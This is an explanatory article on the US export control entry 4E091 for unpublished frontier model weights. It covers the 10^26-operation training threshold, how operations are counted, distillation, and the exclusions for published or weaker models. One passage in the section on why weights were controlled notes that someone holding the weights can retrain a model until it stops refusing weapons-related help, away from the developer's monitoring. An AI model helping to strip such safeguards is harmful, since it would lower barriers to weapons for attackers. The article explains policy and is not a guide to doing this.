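# Export Control Classification 4E091: US Controls on Unpublished Frontier Model Weights, 2025–2026

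## What export classification 4E091 was

Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 was an entry on the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of civilian and dual-use items whose export may need a license. It covered the unpublished weights of artificial intelligence models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, created the entry in January 2025. BIS never enforced it and removed it from the regulations on November 19, 2026.

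The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 4E091 in an interim final rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) (the 2025 rule), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the entry in another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the 2026 rule), and wrote there that the 2025 rule "has never been enforced." The entry's detailed text is still worth studying as an attempt to treat a file of numbers as a strategic good.

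### Reading the code

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. The first question about any item is whether it is "subject to the EAR," meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the phrase covers everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some things made abroad with US technology. Published information is not subject to the EAR.

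An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one, usually through an entry on the Commerce Control List. Most goods subject to the EAR are not on the list and carry the catch-all designation EAR99.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the five-character code that identifies each entry. The first digit gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9), and the letter gives one of five product groups: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. Category 4 is computers, so 4E means computer technology. The last three digits normally indicate the reason for the control, with 000 to 099 standing for national security. Although 091 falls in that range, BIS listed regional stability and anti-terrorism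 as its reasons for controlling 4E091, not national security in the technical sense. Regional stability was the more important of the two because BIS applied it to every destination in the world.

Entry 4E091 had no subparagraphs, while many entries on the list have pages of them. Its heading was the whole description of the controlled item: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" A technical note defined "parameters" as any values learned during training and gave "model weights" as their usual name.

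### Exports, licenses and destinations

Export controls attach to movements, and the EAR distinguish several kinds. Applied to weights, they work out as follows.

- An export, which BIS defines in *§ 734.13 Export*, is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. A laboratory in California that copies weights to a server in Frankfurt exports them to Germany. If the file passes through Ireland on the way, the export is still to Germany.
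- A reexport, under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is the onward movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, as when the operator in Frankfurt sends a copy to Singapore.
- A transfer (in-country), under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change of end use or end user inside one foreign country. The file need not move far. If the first German company hands the weights to a second one, that is enough.
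- A deemed export happens without anything leaving the United States. It is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person who is in the country, and the EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A deemed reexport is the same thing abroad, where the recipient comes from a third country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that the deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form in which most software ships. The bureau classified model weights as technology, which the E in 4E091 denotes, so giving an engineer outside those groups access to the weights counted as an export, even within the United States.

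A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A license exception is a standing permission that lets an exporter who meets its conditions proceed without applying. An exporter checks for an exception only after determining that the transaction needs a license. 4E091 had one exception, License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). BIS planned to review license applications for most of the world under a presumption of denial.

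The EAR also sort countries into lettered groups. The AI controls refer repeatedly to Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed destinations, which include China. The 2025 rule treated Macau the same way. The most favored destinations were the "listed countries", made up of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Most countries belonged to neither category. BIS generally considered where the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered as well as where the shipment was going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country did not count as local.

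### What training produces

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on the user's input. Its designers choose the operations and how to arrange them, which is called the architecture, and write them in code. The model can run at that point, but its output is not yet useful.

Before training, a model lacks the right weights. The simplest building block of a model, which BIS used as a worked example in the technical notes to 4E091, is a layer in which every input connects to every output. Each output is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A layer with I inputs and O outputs has I × O weights, so one with a thousand of each has a million weights. To set them, the developer feeds in training data, and an optimization algorithm measures the error in the output, works backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to it,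 and adjusts every weight slightly. This process repeats until the outputs are good.

The finished weights are a file. Anyone with that file, the architecture and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

### Why BIS controlled the weights

BIS did not control the architecture or the code because, it said, developers often publish them, and a competitor can reverse-engineer those that are unpublished, perhaps far more easily than it could train a new set of weights. An adversary that had everything except the weights would have a program that produced meaningless outputs. To train replacement weights, it would need thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. BIS therefore considered the weights the hardest part of a model to replace, and so the part most worth guarding.

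Ordinary computer equipment can store, copy and send the same file. BIS considered weights a greater risk than chips in this respect, because chips have to be smuggled physically and cannot be duplicated like a file, while stolen weights can be sent anywhere in the world at once, in any number of copies. Its most serious conclusion was that a single diversion could be permanent. A terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep all of the model's abilities indefinitely, and there would be little prospect of stopping the copies from spreading further.

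BIS also argued that having a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers of the most advanced models build in these safeguards so that chatbots and other applications refuse to help with, for example, nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons. BIS gave the argument one sentence and cited no study, but the mechanism is straightforward. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, without anyone else knowing, whereas someone using the developer's servers has to get past the refusals from outside, through an account that the developer can monitor and close.

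BIS wanted to control the physical location of the weights, so the 2025 rule placed no new restriction on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to a model on another company's computers. A foreign hospital or bank could keep using a model that fell under 4E091.

Thieves do not apply for export licenses, so 4E091 addressed theft only indirectly. BIS reasoned that every copy stored outside the United States added some risk of theft or diversion, even with a vetted recipient in an allied country, so the government should limit where lawful copies went and set conditions on how their holders secured them. That reasoning is sensible for copies abroad, but the control did less to protect the original weights, because it governed transfers and set no standard for how a developer guarded weights on its own servers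 in the United States.

BIS based its concerns largely on two government assessments from 2024. It took the view that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance from the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published that February. It also relied on an April report by the Department of Homeland Security on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which found that advances in AI may lower the barriers to such weapons for both states and non-state groups.

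According to BIS, a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting. The troubleshooting is perhaps more important, because that is where an amateur would otherwise get stuck. BIS also said that direct access to weights might let an attacker build AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. It cited its reasoning for the 2022 chip controls, that foreign militaries would use advanced AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

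These assessments were forecasts, as their wording ("potential," "may") reflects. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had already shown "concerning capabilities," BIS wrote, but their weights were stored all over the world and foreign suppliers offered comparable models, so controlling them would have been ineffective. The case for 4E091 therefore rested on the next generation of models. According to BIS, technical experts across the government agreed that models trained at 10^26 operations would significantly reduce the barriers to dangerous activities. One benefit BIS expected from the control was time to understand the risks of each generation, and develop protections, before its weights spread.

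BIS also considered the drawbacks of restricting exports of model weights. It expected advanced models to help with health care, education, food supply and climate change, and thought that organizations abroad might find uses that American companies would miss. US developers also needed, for commercial reasons, to keep copies of their models in foreign data centers to serve foreign customers well. BIS therefore chose a license requirement with an exception for trusted recipients instead of a ban.

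### The chip controls in the same rule

Most of the 2025 rule concerned the chips that developers need to train advanced models; 4E091 was the smaller part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the two controls together. BIS had restricted advanced chips for China since October 2022 and for further countries since 2023, and the 2025 rule extended the license requirement to the whole world. Companies from the listed countries could generally still buy chips for use there without a license, and the strict treatment of arms-embargoed destinations did not change. Each remaining country got an allocation for 2025 to 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Data centers that passed BIS's vetting could receive more. The rule covered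 both chips and weights because a buyer denied only the weights could acquire chips and train its own model, and controls on chips alone would not prevent the sale or theft of a finished model. The chip controls also used 4E091 to define which training was restricted. A company that received chips under License Exception AIA had to agree not to rent them to customers based outside the listed countries for training a 4E091 model.

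### The questions in order

Analysis under the EAR ordinarily began with whether an item was subject to the regulations. Weights in the United States clearly were, unless the developer had published them. For weights trained abroad, the answer depended partly on whether 4E091 described them, so a compliance officer would have done better to start with that entry.

1. Did training the model take 10^26 operations or more, counting everything that BIS required the developer to count?
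2. If so, did an exclusion apply, either because the weights were published or because the model was no better than the best published one?
3. If the developer trained the model outside the United States, or on someone else's computers, did US law reach the weights, and what did the owner of the computers have to do?
4. Was the planned movement an export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export that needed a license, given who would receive the weights and where that recipient had its headquarters?
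5. How would BIS have judged an application?
6. Could the weights go without an application, under License Exception AIA, and how secure did the data center have to be?

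## Counting training operations against the 10^26 threshold

To find out whether 4E091 covered a model, a developer first had to count the operations used to train it. BIS explained how to do this in three technical notes beneath the entry's heading. Two further notes excluded some models that reached 10^26 operations, chiefly those with published weights and those that had fallen behind the best published model.

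### What BIS counted

The "parameters" that BIS controlled included biases as well as network weights. A bias is a number that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Model size did not matter in itself, since a small model trained for a very long time could also reach 10^26. BIS also set no minimum share of a weights file that had to be transferred before the control applied. That raises the question of whether the control covered adapters, the small add-on files that developers produce when they fine-tune a model without altering its original weights. An adapter is useless without the original model, but its values are learned in training, so a cautious exporter would have treated an adapter for a controlled model as controlled.

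BIS counted the mathematical operations used in pre-training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. In pre-training, the long first phase, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. BIS added the phases together, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting one run into two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations. Computing used to collect and curate the training data did not count.

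BIS wanted the count to cover every step of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations." The natural reading is that a developer counted the arithmetic its training method required, which can be less than the arithmetic its chips performed. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. On this reading, the recalculation did not count toward the threshold.

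The rule stated the threshold inconsistently. In parts of the preamble, the explanation that comes before the legal text, BIS wrote "more than" 10^26, while the entry covered 10^26 "or more." The entry was the law, so it covered a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. The difference would hardly have mattered, because nobody can count training operations that precisely.

### Estimating the total

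BIS illustrated the arithmetic with a single layer of N weights, in which every input connects to every output.

1. In the forward pass, the layer turns one training example into an output. This takes N multiplications and about N additions, or 2N operations.
2. In the backward pass, training works out how the error depends on each weight, and also how it depends on each input, so that the layer before can be corrected in turn. Each of these takes about 2N operations, which makes 4N.
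3. One training example therefore takes 6N operations, and D examples take 6ND.

The same estimate works for most of a large language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Text used twice in training counts twice, because the model processes it again. The formula omits some operations, mainly in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in a passage. The omission grows as passages get longer. A developer whose estimate came out near 10^26 would have needed a fuller count.

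Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Only these active parameters do arithmetic for that token, so the formula should count only them. BIS did not mention this design in the technical notes, but the result follows from counting operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations, the same figure that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists. Using all 235 billion parameters would give a figure almost eleven times as high.

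Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that every parameter is active for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI calculates the same figure, a little over a third of the threshold, from the parameter count and dataset size. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Even then, 4E091 would probably not have covered the weights, because Meta published them.

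Now take an invented case, the example model. A US company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens and keeps the weights unpublished:

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26

The example model is at three times the threshold before any fine-tuning. Its developer could check the estimate against the hardware. If 100,000 chips each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about 87 days to do this much work. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of two, the model would still be over the threshold.

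### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. This can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. If BIS had counted only the small model's own training, a company could have used 3 × 10^26 operations to train one model, distilled it into another and exported the second freely.

Under BIS's third technical note, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model as well. Different checkpoints (saved stages of training) and fine-tuned variants of one model counted as a single generating model.

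Suppose the developer of the example model uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a new 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion.

| What the developer counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text, forward passes only: 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) | 4 × 10^24 |
| Training the example model | 3 × 10^26 |
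| Total | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The small model would have exceeded the threshold, although its own training took only 6 percent of that number of operations. If the generating model had been the same size but had published weights, the last item would not have counted and the total would have been 10^25. If only 5 percent of the training had used generated text, the developer would have counted only the small model's own 6 × 10^24 operations.

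When several unpublished models supplied training data for another model, BIS asked the developer to add only the largest of their training operation counts. It also ruled out double counting. If model A helped train models B and C, and both helped train model D, then A's operations counted only once toward D's total.

Crossing the ten percent mark might have raised the number of operations a developer had to add from zero to 3 × 10^26. Because the note applied only to unpublished data, a developer could apparently have avoided it by publishing the generated text. A company that had bought its synthetic data, or produced it through another company's API, would often not have known how many operations had been used to train the model that generated it, and the technical notes gave no method for estimating that number.

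BIS also left the boundary between generating and curating data unclear. Using a model to score web pages and filter out the bad ones is curation, which developers did not have to count. Using a model to rewrite each page in cleaner prose looks more like generating data, but the content comes from elsewhere. Some distillation produces no new text. The large model processes existing text and outputs its probabilities for each next token, and the small model is trained to match them. Those probabilities are arguably model-generated data, but BIS wrote nothing about them.

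### Cases the notes did not settle

Chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, but BIS counted operations without weighting them by precision, so an 8-bit multiplication apparently counted the same as a 16-bit one. By contrast, its measure of chip performance, TPP, multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers. BIS counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations "assuming floating point arithmetic," but did not explain how to treat integer arithmetic, which some low-precision methods use. Developers can also quantize finished weights, reducing their precision to make the file smaller. In its explanation of the rules for foreign-made weights, BIS listed quantization alongside fine-tuning as a form of further training, so quantizing a controlled model would not have removed it from control.

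In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The updates to the weights plainly counted as later training, but it is less clear whether generating the attempts did. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, so if the developer trains on every attempt, counting the generation adds a third. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes about 20N operations per token learned from, more than three times as many as the learning.

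There are two ways to read the notes here. BIS asked for the operations required for "all steps" of training, and a model can't do reinforcement learning without making attempts. On the other hand, the attempts are unpublished data generated by a checkpoint of the same model, and the third technical note counted the generation of such data only above ten percent. A developer with a small amount of reinforcement learning could have argued that the specific rule overrode the general one. The first reading fits BIS's purpose better, because a model gains ability from the whole process.​

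For the example model the answer made no difference. For a model at 9 × 10^25 it could have decided the matter.

**Merged models.** Developers sometimes average the weights of two or more models, which takes almost no computing. Neither the heading nor the notes mentioned merging. If the models came from the same pre-trained original, BIS's ban on double counting suggests counting the shared pre-training once and adding each model's later training. If two models were instead trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations each, the merged weights would depend on 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even though neither training run reached the threshold.

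**Abandoned runs.** A developer may run hundreds of small experiments before the main run, and may abandon a large run that goes wrong. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so counting all of it against the finished model would have raised the total a great deal. BIS tied the count to the training of a particular model, so work that didn't contribute to that model's weights probably didn't count. If the developer resumed an abandoned run from a saved checkpoint, the operations up to that checkpoint would have counted, because they contributed to the final weights.

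### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected the weights. The threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, as the order directed. It was almost five times the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

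BIS quoted the definition of model weights from Executive Order 14110, and the phrase "more than" in the rule's preamble matches the order's wording. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, one week after the 2025 rule took effect, so the 10^26 threshold remained in the rule after the reporting requirement for which the White House had chosen it ended.

The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but BIS did not include an equivalent in 4E091. A specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations therefore fell outside the entry, even though biological weapons were among BIS's main concerns. The EU's AI Act has a lower general threshold than 4E091, using 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks," according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

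### Compute as a proxy for capability

BIS cared about what a model could do, and used training compute, measured in operations, as what it called "a reasonable proxy." It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Researchers disagreed about whether extra compute should go to a bigger model or to more data, but BIS found general agreement that more compute improves performance "given a fixed model architecture." Compute is also practical for a regulator because developers budget it before they start training, so a company can know that it will cross the threshold months before anyone can test the model.

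The argument depends heavily on the condition that the architecture is fixed, but developers keep changing architectures and training methods. BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the same rule that unpublished advances in algorithms had let some developers get more capability from the same computing resources. It accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter because regulators can quantify it, measure it early and verify it from outside. But they considered it an imperfect proxy for risk and opposed using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold was likely to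 fail. Heim and Koessler would also have had reason to worry about 4E091, because crossing its threshold triggered a license requirement rather than just closer scrutiny, unless an exclusion applied.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test using later models. Epoch AI lists its estimates of training compute beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmark results. It labels a compute estimate "confident" when it expects the estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30.

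| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Label | Index score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.0 (129.4–139.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.7 (137.6–144.4) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139.1 (137.0–143.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
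| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | – | 158.6 (156.4–165.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | No estimate | – | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out a month apart with about the same score, but training R1 took roughly a hundredth of the operations. Even if both estimates are off by their full margins in the directions that narrow the gap, R1 took less than a third as many operations as Grok 3. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning better results from the same compute, explains part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, had already scored higher than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the operations, though the intervals for those two models overlap.

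Reinforcement learning accounts for another part. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly with this method. By Epoch AI's estimates, the extra training added about 6 percent to the number of operations while the score rose by nearly 7 points, so a count of operations would barely have reflected the change.

R1 also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute each time it runs. BIS counted only training compute, so this extra compute added nothing to the total. The extra compute also weakens the link between training compute and test scores. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some undocumented models from their benchmark results, but did not do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

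DeepSeek-V4-Pro is perhaps the most awkward case for the threshold. Even ten times its estimated operation count would be just under 10^26, yet it clearly outscored Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which are both probably above the threshold, though its interval overlaps Grok 4's. GPT-5 seems to be a similar case, but its estimate is speculative and the true count could be anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27, so it is weak evidence.

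These comparisons don't show that compute is useless as a measure, because several are between models from different developers or years, and BIS's claim was about holding the method fixed. The strongest models in the table have no compute estimates and may well be far above 10^26. If so, the threshold would have covered the first models to reach a new level of ability, but not those that matched them some months later with less compute. That would limit its value in a control meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. 4E091 would not have covered DeepSeek's models at any level of compute, because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

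### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models at 10^25 or more and put two of them, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. It was much less certain about Opus 4, for which it thought Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

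Epoch AI's later table, which covers models up to June 2026, includes at least three with estimated training compute above 10^26: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. It gives no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the true number is probably higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Too few developers disclose their training compute for outsiders to check the 2027 figure properly.

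The estimates can also change substantially. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations in the mid-2025 list and at 3.8 × 10^26 in the later table, which is about six times higher and above the threshold. Epoch AI infers some estimates from benchmark scores, and its own test of that method found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 10^24. A developer with its own training records would not have had this problem, but a foreign buyer or a cloud provider might have, and so might BIS if a developer declared a model to be just under the threshold.

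A count of models also understates how many sets of weights 4E091 would have covered. Epoch AI counts training runs and treats a model and its later variants as one. BIS included the original pre-training in the total for every variant, so if the developer of the example model made a fine-tuned version for each of fifty customers, each version would have been a controlled item.

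## Exclusions for published weights and for models no better than them

The heading of 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, but two notes excluded some of these models. Note 1 excluded published weights and models made from them with limited further training. Note 2 excluded unpublished models below a second threshold, which would rise as the best published model improved.

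That second threshold has no name in the regulation. Call it B: the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. A model had to reach both 10^26 and B before 4E091 covered it, so the working threshold, T, was whichever number was larger:

T = max(10^26, B)

The two notes reduce to three rules, where C is the total number of operations for a model and A is the part of C that a developer added to already published weights.

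1. 4E091 did not cover published weights, whatever the value of C.
2. It covered unpublished weights trained from scratch if C was at least T.
3. It covered unpublished weights that a developer had trained further from published ones only if C was at least T and A was more than a quarter of T.

The "quarter of T" is the most natural reading of an unclear cross-reference, not BIS's own wording.

The example model from the previous section used 3 × 10^26 operations. 4E091 covered its weights if B was 2 × 10^26 but not if B was 4 × 10^26, even though the model was the same. As long as B was below 10^26, Note 2 had no effect, because the heading already excluded everything under 10^26.

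### Published weights

Section 734.7(a) of the EAR treats technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for instance on a website anyone can visit. Published technology is not subject to the EAR, so this part of Note 1 restated a general rule.

The exclusion depended only on whether the developer had published the weights themselves. Posting them was enough, even if the developer kept its training data and code secret. Publishing a detailed paper and selling access through an API was not enough if the developer kept the weights to itself. The answer is less clear for the many open-weight models whose licenses set conditions. Weights released with a ban on certain uses probably counted as published, because such a ban does not stop anyone from passing the file on. Weights that a developer gave only to researchers who promised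 not to share them did not count.

Under the rule, a US company needed a license to send controlled weights to one hospital in Brazil, but could publish the same file to the whole world, including China, without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security openly accepted this, writing that the benefits of letting developers publish without a license outweighed the risks "for now." Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This is a good reason not to require licenses for copies of a file that is already public, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to publish unregulated.

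BIS did not address leaks in either note. If weights that a thief posted online counted as published, one leak would have ended the control on the stolen model and might also have raised B for other developers' models.

Published weights were not subject to the EAR at all. Unpublished weights that either note excluded from 4E091 generally remained subject to the EAR, so part 744's restrictions on particular end users and end uses, such as weapons programs, still applied to them.

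### Further training on published weights

BIS expected people to fine-tune open models for useful purposes and did not want a small amount of extra training to subject the resulting model to export controls. It therefore allowed some additional training, but gave two figures for the fixed part of the allowance: 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in Note 1. Note 1 had the force of law, so the larger figure applied. As of July 2026, the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) listed no correction.

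The difference could have determined whether 4E091 covered a model's weights. Suppose a company took a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and trained it with another 2.2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. If B was no higher than 8 × 10^25, 4E091 would have covered the new weights under the preamble's figure but not under the figure in the note.

Note 1 set the allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2," whichever was higher. The quoted phrase could refer to B, which comes from Note 2. But it could also refer to the entry's Technical Note 2, which defined the word "operations," and in that case the 25 percent might apply to the published model's own training operations.

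The first reading is better because elsewhere in the rule BIS used "Note 2" for the exclusion and "Technical Notes" for the counting rules. The arithmetic also supports it, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. If the percentage applied to B, it replaced the fixed figure when B passed 10^26, and the allowance was always a quarter of the working threshold. With the preamble's figure, the switch would come at 8 × 10^25, which has no other role in the rule.

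Still, BIS was not careful with these labels. In section 748.3(f), on classification requests, it sent readers to the "technical notes" for instructions on self-classification that are actually in Note 2. The choice of reading could change the answer in either direction:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the published model | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Further training (A) | 8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
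| Total (C) | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Allowance as 25 percent of B | 5 × 10^25, so covered | 10^26, so not covered |
| Allowance as 25 percent of the published model's training | 10^26, so not covered | 8 × 10^25, so covered |

In January 2025, the allowance mattered mostly for future models. A model that stayed within it could reach T only if the published original accounted for at least three quarters of T, which was 7.5 × 10^25 operations at the time. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A company would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25 to reach 10^26, more than twice what Note 1 allowed.

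BIS did not explain how to count operations across a chain of fine-tuned models. Suppose one company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model and sells the result privately to a second company, which adds 2 × 10^25 more. The natural count is 4 × 10^25, because counting starts from the last published weights. If the first company publishes its version instead, only the second company's 2 × 10^25 operations count.

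That suggests a way around the control. With B at 2 × 10^26, the developer of the example model could have published a checkpoint after 2.5 × 10^26 operations and used the full allowance of 5 × 10^25 to finish training in private. I doubt many companies would have wanted to do this, since their competitors would have received most of the model free.

A developer could also merge a controlled model with a published one by averaging their weights. The result would derive partly from a published model, but it would make little sense to exempt it for that reason. Counting all of the controlled model's training as "additional" avoids that outcome.

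### What determined B

Finding B under Note 2 took three steps.

1. Identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks."
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Do not let the number fall when training methods improve.

B could therefore differ from the number of operations the publisher had used. If a company used 5 × 10^26 operations to train an open model that others could match with 2 × 10^26 using published techniques, B was 2 × 10^26.

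BIS included the last step "to provide certainty." Without it, a company could have exported a model lawfully in March and needed a license for the same file in June because someone had published a better optimizer. But it is unclear exactly what BIS meant to freeze. Suppose B is 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, published methods are four times as efficient, and a laboratory publishes a stronger model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match with the new methods. On a narrow reading, B stays at 2 × 10^26 because it cannot fall, and the example model needs a license. On a broader reading, the exporter calculates how many operations it would have taken to match the stronger model with the old methods, so B rises to 6 × 10^26 and the example model needs no license.

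A more basic difficulty is that BIS described one test in the preamble and wrote another into the entry. The preamble has BIS sparing closed models that are "less powerful" than the most powerful open one. Note 2 compares operations, and two developers can get very different models from the same number. With B at 2 × 10^26, three invented models would have come out as follows:

| Developer's methods | Operations | Compared with the best published model | Covered by 4E091? |
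|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient and secret | 1.5 × 10^26 | Stronger | No |
| Ordinary | 3 × 10^26 | Stronger | Yes |
| Inefficient | 2.5 × 10^26 | Weaker | Yes |

An efficient developer could have sent its model abroad without a 4E091 license even if it was the best in the world, while an inefficient developer would have needed a license for a model worse than one available as a free download. BIS had reason to expect this, because it cited proprietary advances in algorithms as one reason closed models led open ones. It presumably compared training operations because developers know that number early and the entry's heading already depended on it. Comparing test scores directly would have followed BIS's stated purpose more closely.

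Distillation makes B even harder to determine, because BIS did not say which training methods qualified. Training a new model on a published model's output may be the way to match it with the fewest operations, and under the technical notes the operations spent training a published teacher did not count. If this method qualified, B could have been very low. But if the best open model had itself learned from an unpublished teacher, the operations spent training that teacher might have counted under the same notes and pushed B well above 10^26.

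B also has to be estimated, because it is the compute that a hypothetical training run would need using the best public techniques. Suppose an exporter estimates B at 2 × 10^26 and trusts the figure to within a factor of 3, the margin Epoch AI uses for its "confident" label. The true value could be from about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, and the example model could fall above or below it.

### Which benchmarks

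BIS named no benchmarks in the rule, and it described combined benchmark results as "aggregate" in Note 2 but "average" in section 748.3(f). An average is one kind of aggregate, and other kinds can rank models differently. For example, if model P scores 90 percent on an easy test and 30 percent on a hard one, while model Q scores 80 and 38, P has the higher average, 60 to 59. If the hard test counts double, Q leads by 52 to 50.

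Scores also depend on test conditions. A reasoning model may score much higher when it can write at length before answering, and an agent may need a search tool or a place to run code. Someone would have had to decide whether to compare models at their best settings or under equal conditions.

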